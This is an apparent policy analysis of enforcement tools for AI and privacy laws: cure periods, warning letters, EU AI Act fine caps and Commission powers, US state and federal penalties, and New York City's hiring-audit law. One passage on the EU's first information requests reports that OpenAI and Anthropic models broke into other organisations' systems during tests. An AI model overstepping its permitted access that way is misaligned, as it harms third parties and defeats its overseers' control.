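| Breach of the GDPR | 43% |
| Breach of the GDPR, with possible fines | 50% |

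Letters worked better than emails (44% against 34%), and messages from the law group worked better than those from the computer scientists. The share of owners persuaded in those five weeks ranged from 18% for an email from the computer scientists about privacy to 61% for a letter from the law group that mentioned fines. None of the senders could fine anyone, so the effect came from the information and how seriously owners took it.

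A mistake by the researchers produced a small test of escalation. Everyone due a second letter from the law group got the version that mentioned fines, whatever their first letter had said. After the second letter, 45% of the owners whose first letter had also mentioned fines corrected the fault, compared with 32% of those whose first letter had mentioned only the GDPR and 30% of those whose first letter had mentioned only privacy.

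This is the opposite of what a simple case for starting gently would predict. Owners who had already ignored one threat should have been harder to persuade. Maass and colleagues suspect that some people recognised the letterhead and assumed they had already read the message. The groups were small (117 to 169 sites each) and the comparison was unplanned. Still, the result gives regulators a reason to mention the possible penalty in the first letter, even if they don't intend to impose it yet.

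The corrections also lasted, as would be expected of one-time fixes. Seven months after the study, only 3.5% of the sites that had complied were in breach again.

Many of these owners hadn't made a calculated decision to break the law. In a follow-up survey, 19.5% said they hadn't known their site used Google Analytics. Of the people who contacted the researchers, 27% asked for help and 34% thanked them. About half of all notified owners seem to have used a free online tool the researchers had built to check whether the fault was gone. Of the sites that complied after a check, a quarter did so within about three minutes of their first check.

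Of the owners who complied, 36% went further than the law required and removed Google Analytics altogether, losing their visitor statistics. That loss may not matter much for a small website, but the removals suggest that a warning can also make people give up lawful and useful tools.

### Letters to taxpayers

Tax authorities have run far more experiments of this kind. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combines the results of randomised trials in which authorities sent taxpayers different messages. Its main figures come from 44 papers. On average, 25% of the taxpayers who received no message complied. This share is low because more than half of the estimates concern people who were already late.

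| Message | Average share who comply |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| Neutral reminder | 27.7% |
| Reminder with a moral or other non-threatening message | 29.1% |
| Reminder that mentions audits or penalties | 30.9% |

Mentioning audits or penalties added 3.2 percentage points to the effect of a reminder, while the other messages added 1.4. The gap remained, at 2.4 points, when Antinyan and Asatryan compared messages within the same trial. The letters didn't change anyone's actual chance of an audit or the size of any fine.

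Even these modest estimates may be too high. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers had selectively reported favourable results. They also cite earlier work on experiments in other fields, where the effects in trials run by government behavioural units were about one sixth the size of those published by academics. In the tax trials, the effects were strongest soon after the letter, so some people may only have paid earlier.

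The most threatening tax letters raised compliance by about 6 percentage points, compared with 47 for the messages to website owners. This is probably because paying a tax bill costs money and changing a setting doesn't, though there were other differences, including the kind of people involved and the free help that website owners received. Regulators should still be cautious about expecting results like the website owners' when compliance is expensive.

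### Notices with a threat behind them

The privacy campaign group noyb gave companies something closer to a cure period. In May 2021 it sent draft legal complaints to more than 500 companies whose cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking, appeared to break the GDPR. Many of the banners had no "reject" button on the first screen. noyb included instructions for changing the banner and gave each company a month to do so before it would file the complaint with a data protection authority.

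In August 2021, noyb reported that companies had corrected 42% of the violations, but that 82% of companies were still breaking the law in at least one way. It filed 422 complaints. There was no control group, so some of these companies might have changed their banners anyway. Statistics on cures can also mislead, because a regulator that counted corrected violations would report moderate success even though fewer than one in five companies had fully complied.

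Changing a cookie banner takes little technical work, but it can reduce a site's advertising income, because many visitors will reject tracking if they can do so easily. This may be why so many companies made only some of the changes.

California's consumer privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days to correct a violation after a notice from the attorney general. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the businesses that had received a notice had complied within the 30 days. The other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final share that complied could have been higher. Typical corrections included rewriting a privacy policy or adding a link that let people stop the sale of their data.

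These businesses knew that the attorney general could sue them, which may explain why they did better than noyb's group. But he chose whom to notify and had no comparison group. The figure also comes from his own office, whose work it describes.

Until the end of 2024, Connecticut's privacy law required the attorney general to offer 60 days to cure a violation. In a February 2024 report on the law's first six months, his office described more than a dozen cure notices, many about missing or inadequate privacy notices. Those cure notices are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate.

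Connecticut's attorney general sent a notice in November 2023 to TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace, because its privacy notice was largely unreadable and some of the tools for exercising privacy rights didn't work. The company repeatedly told his office that it had fixed the problems when it hadn't. It settled for $85,000 in July 2025, about 20 months after the notice.

In June 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began a two-year trial of using reprimands in place of most fines, but only for public bodies. The commissioner, John Edwards, argued that fining a hospital or council takes money from public services and so punishes the victims of a data breach a second time. His office published the reprimands and kept fines for the most serious cases, but reduced even those. It fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for exposing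 the details of its entire workforce, instead of the £5.6 million it would otherwise have imposed.

The regulator issued about 60 reprimands during the trial and decided in December 2024 to continue the policy. But the trial couldn't show whether reprimands prevent breaches as well as fines do, since it had no comparison group. The result is also hard to apply to companies, because a public body doesn't profit from neglecting data protection as a company might, and it may care more about embarrassment in front of ministers or voters.

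### Does a cure right make the first breach free?

The main objection to a guaranteed cure period is that a company can break the law until the regulator notices and then stop without paying anything. The high success rates don't address this objection, because they only measure what companies did after receiving a notice.

The employer in the earlier example saves $100,000 a year by skipping a safeguard and has a one-in-ten chance of being detected each year, so it complies only if the fine is at least $1 million. If it has a cure right, the first detection costs it nothing, so even a $1 billion fine gives it no reason to comply before it receives a notice. The notice arrives after ten years on average, by which time the employer has saved $1 million.

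The employer's next step depends on whether it can use the cure right again. If it can't, another violation after the first notice could bring a fine, so the employer keeps complying. In that case, the cure right has delayed compliance by ten years. If it can, the employer may drop the safeguard as soon as the regulator closes the file and wait for another notice without a fine.

Colorado's law allows the attorney general to refuse a cure period to repeat offenders. Texas has no such exception, but a company there must state in writing that it has changed its policies, and it can face a penalty if it breaks that statement. A penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 per violation may not deter a company that saves $100,000 a year by not complying, unless the court counts many violations.

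Better detection shortens the wait but doesn't remove the incentive to wait for a notice. Suppose compliance takes a single payment of $100,000, and the company values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. If the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of checking at the start of each year, waiting for the notice reduces the expected cost to about $69,000 in today's money. With a one-in-two chance, it's about $95,000. The company gains nothing by waiting only if the regulator is certain to check immediately.

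The regulator can restore some deterrence by sometimes refusing a cure. If *r* is the chance of refusal, Becker's condition for complying from the start becomes

*p* × *r* × *F* ≥ *c*

where *p* is now the chance of detection. If the regulator refuses a cure half the time, the fine needed in the first example doubles from $1 million to $2 million. This is the main advantage of a warning that the regulator may skip. Most companies can still receive one, but none can count on it.

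Detection is probably rare in both Texas and Colorado. In Texas, a consumer complaint allows the attorney general to demand information from a company, but the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers it unclear whether he can do so on his own initiative. Neither state's AI law lets individuals sue. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Companies' main duty in Colorado is to tell people about the use of an automated tool, so when a company ignores that duty, the people affected have less reason to complain.

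Colorado's exception for knowing violations should apply to the employer in this example, which has deliberately chosen to wait. But the attorney general has to show what the company knew. A company that avoids checking its own systems leaves less evidence, so the exception may reward companies that don't check. Texas law encourages companies to check their systems, because a company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through testing or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. Oddly, this defence doesn't expressly require the company to correct what it finds.

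Few real companies behave exactly like the one in these calculations. Some fear bad publicity, and many of the website owners in Germany didn't know about the fault. A cure period barely weakens deterrence for companies like those, because they weren't weighing up the fine. The objection is strongest for large companies with lawyers who can estimate the risk, and for duties expensive enough to make waiting worthwhile.

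### Why California and Connecticut changed course

In 2019, before California had begun to enforce the law, Attorney General Xavier Becerra supported a bill to remove the right to cure, calling it a "free pass" in his announcement. The bill failed, but in November 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that ended the automatic right from January 2023. California's privacy regulator can still give a business time to correct a violation. When deciding whether to do so, the regulator may consider whether the business intended to break the law and whether the business tried to fix the problem before hearing from the regulator.

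The second consideration gives businesses a reason to act early, because doing so improves their chance of leniency. Under the old rule, they lost nothing by waiting for a notice.

The case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora was among the last under the old system. Sephora failed to correct violations within its 30 days and agreed in August 2022 to pay $1.2 million. Announcing the settlement, Bonta said that the law had been in effect for more than two years and that businesses had no excuses left.

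Connecticut's original law guaranteed companies a chance to correct mistakes for the first 18 months, which gave them time to learn the rules. Since January 2025 the attorney general has decided case by case whether to offer that chance. He can consider the number of violations, the company's size and complexity, the likelihood of harm to the public, and whether the cause was a human or technical error.

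One of the two main arguments for cure rights is that small firms can't afford specialist lawyers and may break a rule without realising it. A $10,000 penalty could also hurt a small business far more than a large one. The German experiment partly supports this argument, since many owners acted quickly once someone explained the problem. But a regulator with discretion, such as Connecticut's, can take a company's size into account without guaranteeing the largest companies a chance to correct their violations.

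The other argument is that AI rules are often unclear, and South Korea is a good example. Jo (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that the government's help desk had received 461 online queries by September. Of these, 212 were about transparency duties and 117 were about which systems count as "high-impact" AI, the class with stricter duties. The ministry's guidelines allow companies to mark AI-generated content invisibly, in a form only machines can read, but also require them to tell users in words or speech. A legal expert told Jo that this causes confusion because the Act itself doesn't separate visible from invisible marks. In November, Kim (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* that critics still found it unclear who owed which duties.

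Colorado may have a similar problem. Its attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify what companies must disclose after an unfavourable decision. The duties begin that day, so companies could have little time to read the final rules before they have to follow them.

Punishing a company for misreading an ambiguous rule is unfair and teaches others little, which is a strong argument for leniency in the first years of a law. It is a weaker argument for a permanent right like the one in Texas, because rules usually become clearer as regulators publish guidance and courts decide cases. Some duties are also clear from the beginning, so a company that has never written a required document can't blame ambiguity.

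### Cheap corrections and expensive ones

Nearly all the evidence on warnings about digital rules concerns faults that anyone can see from outside and that a company can correct quickly. Maass and colleagues chose the fault they studied because software could detect it without error, it was easy to fix, and owners had no incentive to keep it. Missing privacy notices and faulty cookie banners are also visible to any visitor.

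Many duties in Colorado's AI law are of this type. Companies must tell people that they use an automated tool, explain unfavourable decisions and keep records. Warnings may work well for these duties, although offering a meaningful human review of each contested decision will cost more. The state's separate discrimination laws still cover discrimination by a hiring tool, and the right to cure doesn't apply to those laws.

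Changing how a model behaves could take longer than 60 days, because a company might have to collect new data, retrain the model and test it again. The quickest fix would often be to stop using the model. Companies with a cheap alternative might do this, as many of the German website owners did, but a company whose main product depends on the model would have much more reason to resist.

The company that receives the notice may also be unable to make the correction. Reed and colleagues say that knowledge about an AI system's risks tends to stay with the firm that created those risks, probably because of commercial confidentiality. Some risks appear only when components from several firms interact. An employer with a faulty hiring tool can ask its vendor for a new version, but the vendor may have to ask the developer of the underlying model. A cure period that starts when the employer receives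 its notice doesn't allow extra time for these requests.

Regulators would also find it harder to check a correction to an AI system. Connecticut's officials could see that TicketNetwork hadn't fixed its privacy notice, because the notice was on its website. If a company claims to have removed a bias from a model, an official has to test the model or trust the company's documents. An AI agent can also change its behaviour as it interacts with other systems, so a correction that passes a test on day 60 may not last.

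## How fines are set and raised in AI laws

When a company ignores a warning or lets a cure period run out, most regulators turn to fines. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine depends on the company's turnover. California and New York use fixed dollar amounts, and bills in the US Congress would fine companies by the day. China's algorithm rules combine very small fines with the power to freeze a service.

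### The three caps in the EU AI Act

Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps fines at either a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum. The caps are 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for breaches of most other duties, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities false or incomplete information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies, which EU law generally defines as having fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover.

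Suppose a company with €40 billion in turnover fails to label its deepfakes, which falls under the 3% tier. The cap for a large company is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so it could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A small firm's cap is the lower of the two amounts, which is €300,000 for a firm with €10 million in turnover. Under the rule for large companies, that firm could have owed €15 million, or a year and a half of revenue.

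The Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted an amending regulation that extended part of this protection to "small mid-caps". These companies are too large for the small-firm class but have fewer than 750 employees and, in most cases, no more than €150 million in turnover. They get the lower figure in the 3% and 1% tiers, but not for prohibited practices.

| Company's turnover | Prohibited practice | Most other duties | False information |
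|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small firm) | €700,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| €200 million | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €40 billion | €2.8 billion | €1.2 billion | €400 million |

For most duties, companies slightly too big to be small mid-caps face the highest maximum fines relative to turnover. A company with €200 million in turnover could be fined 7.5% of it, and the share falls to 3% only when turnover reaches €500 million. For prohibited practices, small mid-caps can be fined a larger share of turnover than small firms. The small mid-cap in the table could be fined up to 35% of its annual turnover, and the small firm up to 7%.

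Since 2 December 2026, the list of prohibited practices has also included AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban can also apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and its provider has no reasonable safeguards against them.

### From the cap to the actual fine

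An authority sets the fine within the cap by weighing factors that include the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, the company's size and market share, and the money it made or saved through the breach. Reporting the breach and reducing the harm to the people affected can both count in the company's favor. The authority should also consider whether another authority has already fined the company for the same conduct, which could happen if a biased hiring tool breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR.

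Article 99 has no formula for combining these factors, so two national authorities could set very different fines for the same breach. Data protection authorities faced this problem under the GDPR, and in 2023 their joint board adopted guidelines with starting points for fines. The fine for a minor breach starts at no more than 10% of the legal maximum, for a moderate one at 10% to 20%, and for a serious one at 20% to 100%. The authority then adjusts the amount. If AI authorities did the same, the company with €40 billion in turnover would have a cap of €1.2 billion, and its fine for a moderate breach would start at €120 million to €240 million.

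The amending regulation also lets the AI Office recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources, from companies under its supervision that don't comply. For a small firm whose fine is capped at €300,000, these costs could exceed the fine.

The amendment also widened the 3% tier for these companies. Article 99 lists the duties in that tier, and member states decide on penalties for any duty it leaves out. When the AI Office enforces the Act, the 3% cap covers every applicable duty, including those Article 99 doesn't list.

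If the AI Office issues a formal decision demanding information, a company that refuses to answer can be fined up to the 3% cap, while one that answers falsely can be fined only up to the 1% cap. A company with something to hide therefore risks a smaller fine by lying than by staying silent, unless the office also discovers the original breach.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, covers fines on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose such a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whereas Article 99 lists intent and negligence among the factors to weigh.

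Article 101 does not lower the maximum fine for small firms. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could be fined up to €300,000 over an AI hiring tool but up to €15 million over a general-purpose model, although the Commission must still keep the fine proportionate. This difference is arguably reasonable, because a new AI developer may have few employees and enough investor money to train a dangerous model, but so little revenue that a fine of 3% of it would not deter the firm.

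Article 101 also punishes false answers more severely than Article 99. A provider that misleads the Commission, ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model faces the same 3% cap as one that breaks a main duty.

The list of factors is shorter for general-purpose models. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider has made, including those in codes of practice. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice for these models may therefore have a stronger case for a smaller fine.

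The 2026 amendment added periodic penalties to the Act, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It did not change Article 101, which mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when describing how to set amounts but gives the Commission power to impose only fines.

This omission matters because periodic penalties add up quickly. The AI Office can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €5.5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion. At that rate, the total would exceed the €1.2 billion cap on an ordinary fine after 219 days. The period is the same for any company whose cap is 3% of annual turnover, because both the cap and the daily penalty are percentages of turnover.

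A company that runs a chatbot on its own model has duties under both sets of rules. The AI Office could use daily penalties to make the company label the chatbot's output, but probably not to make it reduce a danger in the model itself, which is arguably the more urgent problem.

### How the Commission can act against a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it normally starts informally. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission page, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with a company, and it may use its formal powers when those aren't enough. The Office had been holding these discussions since the duties began in August 2025.

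The first formal step is an information request under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, or for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must include a deadline and list the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts, can ask the Commission to send such a request.

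If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself test the model under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm from one of the most advanced models. Examples include help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it when it tests an AI model. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the provider can't watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. It can appoint outside testers, but must check whether they have had contracts with that provider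 or any other in at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission can then use *Article 93* to ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but a withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't carry out these requests. The company can also offer its own commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

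Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to act. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The Commission doesn't have to follow this order. It can fine a company for a refusal at any step, including the first. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding of a breach. This interim power suits catastrophic risks for which a warning would come too late, but a company might challenge it in court. The power appears in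 the Commission's procedural regulation, not in the Act's articles on requests, evaluations, measures and fines.

The Commission has no good response to a company that ignores a request to withdraw a model. It can fine the company up to 3% of turnover, but it can't add a penalty for each further day of noncompliance. If the model earns the company more than the fine, the company might keep selling it and pay.

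### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September instead, probably confusing the date of the requests with the day the Commission spoke to the press about them, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported.

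Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. According to Euractiv, that figure refers to questions about copyright, while questions about security went to some developers of the most advanced models.

The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

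The Commission was therefore already escalating. It sent formal requests to companies that had ignored its informal questions, and Virkkunen said that some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Regulators following Scholz's model would make the same distinction. However, the requests came a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so the Commission also had political reasons to act quickly.

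The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the new rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 makes no such exception for model providers. Still, Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request if a company didn't answer the first, and that the company would risk a fine only if it failed to answer the second.

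On 11 September a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. He answered that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

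A recall might be hard to carry out because many European businesses could depend on a leading model. A threat to withdraw the model may therefore be no more credible than the threat to the television station in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. Threats of fines or of orders to reduce a particular risk are more credible.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. It employs more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which quotes Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Many of the 40 have technical backgrounds, but not all of them are evaluators. Even if they were, the office would have little more than one for each company that received a request. The amending regulation requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but doesn't name a figure.

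Outside help could make up for some of this. The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and another for businesses that build products on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who reports a skipped safety test can save the office months of investigation and raise the chance of detection without more staff.

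### Fixed sums in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Only these large developers can face the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

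The penalty covers missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements about catastrophic risk, and failure to follow the developer's own framework. Penalizing the last of these gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. For example, a developer breaks the law if it commits to ten safety tests and runs eight, but may comply if it commits to only five and runs them all.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and raises the penalty for repeat offenders. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

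For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue and a $3 million fine about 39 minutes. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine equals more than two days of revenue.

California's legislature had earlier tried to link penalties to the cost of training a model. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million, a hundred times the amounts in New York's law. Such a penalty grows with the model's likely capabilities and applies even to a developer without revenue.

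### Daily penalties in Congress

In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the US Department of Commerce. Mills reports that it includes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, per day. At that rate, one violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million. The same article misdates the EU's first requests, so the $250,000 figure is less certain than the amounts taken from statutes.

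The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from a year earlier, would set a minimum penalty instead of a maximum. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a penalty of at least $1 million a day for developers that deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme. A minimum prevents a lenient court from reducing the penalty to a token sum, but it also prevents courts from going below that amount for a developer that misses a deadline by accident.

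A fixed daily fine is much harder on smaller companies than the EU's percentage-based fine. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so a $250,000 daily fine takes 18% of its revenue. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the same fine takes about 0.2%. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, the Schatz–Warner penalty is higher than the EU's maximum for companies with less than about $1.8 billion in annual revenue, and lower for larger ones.

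The effect of a daily penalty also depends on when the count begins. New York City's law on hiring tools counts every day of unlawful use, so a company owes more the longer it hides a breach. The EU's periodic penalties run from a date the AI Office sets in its decision, so they enforce an order rather than punish earlier conduct. If the Schatz–Warner penalty ran from the first day of a breach, a company that hid the breach for two years could owe about $182 million when regulators found it.

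### China's order, warning and fine

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the software that ranks search results, fills news feeds and assigns orders to delivery drivers. For most breaches that no other law penalises, officials first warn the company, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

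This is close to a true enforcement ladder, because the company's refusal normally brings the harsher sanction. But officials can skip the warning stage in serious cases, and the rules don't define "serious", so a company can't count on avoiding a penalty for a first breach as it can in Texas.

The fine is trivial for any large company, but the suspension is a serious penalty. A news app that can't publish anything new will lose users within days, and an outage of even a few hours could cost it more than $14,000.

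The draft of China's 2023 measures on generative AI included fines of up to 100,000 yuan for companies that refused to correct a breach, but the final version dropped them. When no other law sets a penalty, officials warn the company, criticise it publicly and order a correction. They can then suspend the service.

Other Chinese laws allow much larger fines. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. In 2022 the ride-hailing company Didi was fined about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaching that law and two others on data and cybersecurity. A Chinese company with an unlawful algorithm can therefore face a far larger fine if the algorithm also misuses personal data.

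### What each design rewards

Suppose two AI developers each commit one breach, one with annual revenue of 500 million euros or dollars and the other with 40 billion. For daily penalties, the breach continues for 100 days after they start to accrue. The last two columns show the maximum penalty as a share of annual revenue.

| Design | Example | Revenue of 500 million | Revenue of 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
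| Fixed sum | California, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0025% |
| Higher sum for repeats | New York, $3 million after the first violation | 0.6% | 0.0075% |
| Share of turnover | EU fine for models, 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Fixed sum per day | Schatz–Warner bill, $250,000 | 5% | 0.06% |
| Share of turnover per day | EU penalty for AI systems, 5% of daily turnover | 1.4% | 1.4% |

A fixed sum favours large companies, because they can treat it as a minor business expense. If a developer saves $50 million by skipping safety work, California's penalty can't wipe out that gain unless a court finds at least 50 violations, even if the developer is certain to be caught. In New York it would take 18. These penalties make more sense for duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a document that the developer has already written. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of such duties, so their low penalties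 are more reasonable than a comparison with the EU's suggests.

A turnover cap grows with the company. In the same example, with €50 million saved and a cap of €1.2 billion, the Commission would need only about a 4% chance of catching the developer for the expected fine to equal the savings, if it always imposed the maximum. If it typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, it would need a 42% chance. The fine companies expect matters more than the cap, and the Commission has no record of fines under the AI Act for them to judge by.

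Turnover is also an imperfect measure of what a company can pay or what it gained from the violation. A 3% fine could take a whole year's profit from a retailer with thin margins, but might take only a month's from a software company. Without the €15 million alternative, an AI developer that spends billions but has little revenue would pay hardly anything.

One-time fines do little to make a company end a breach quickly. If it expects the same fine whether it stops today or in six months, the fine gives it no reason to stop sooner. EU authorities can raise a fine for a longer breach, but the company can only guess by how much. With a daily penalty, the company can calculate what delay will cost, and it loses money by continuing if the penalty is higher than its daily profit from the breach. If an unlawful AI product earns €2 million a day, a daily penalty of €5.5 million would give its owner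 a strong reason to stop, but €250,000 would be too little.

Daily penalties suit breaches that a company can end, such as withholding a document or keeping a banned product on sale, but are useless against a breach that is over in a moment, such as releasing a model's weights. Retraining a model may take months, and a penalty that starts before a company could reasonably finish punishes it for a delay it can't avoid. The AI Act deals with this by requiring the AI Office to allow a reasonable time to comply with its order.

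Higher penalties for repeat offenders depend on a reliable record of past violations. If a company settles without admitting a violation, its next violation may count as its first. A violation in California also doesn't count as a first violation in New York. Few companies are large enough to fall under the RAISE Act, and each may face only one or two cases in a decade, so the $3 million penalty for repeat violations could go unused for years.

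The EU has the beginnings of such a record. The AI Office must publish its decisions against providers of AI systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty, and member states must report their fines to the Commission every year. A national authority could use this information to check whether a company had broken the same rule in another country, but an earlier violation would not raise the maximum fine.

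## Whether fines change behaviour

New York City's law on hiring algorithms is a useful test of whether fines change what companies do, because it relies mainly on fines and both researchers and state auditors have checked how it works.

### Duties and fines in New York

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that screens applicants with an automated tool to have the tool audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The same rules apply to promotions.

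The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 without breaking this law, because its fines are for failing to disclose bias, and the bias itself is left to other laws.

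The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day. Each later violation, which can mean each further day of use, carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum for an employer at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. The law also treats each failure to notify an applicant as a separate violation, so an employer that left 2,000 people uninformed could owe nearly $3 million if the city counted every applicant.

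The law has no cure period. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order an employer to comply.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for bias audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

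| Employers | Number | Published a bias audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and had found 116 bias audits by November 2024. Some reports contained several audits. The search still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

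Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for the situation in which an outsider can't tell whether an absence is lawful or a breach. They reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

The difficulty comes from the definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion has no duties under the law, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

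An employer without a visible audit isn't necessarily breaking the law. It may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It may have emailed its notices, or put its audit on a page the students missed, though hiding an audit on an obscure page could be a breach. But it may also have never heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it.

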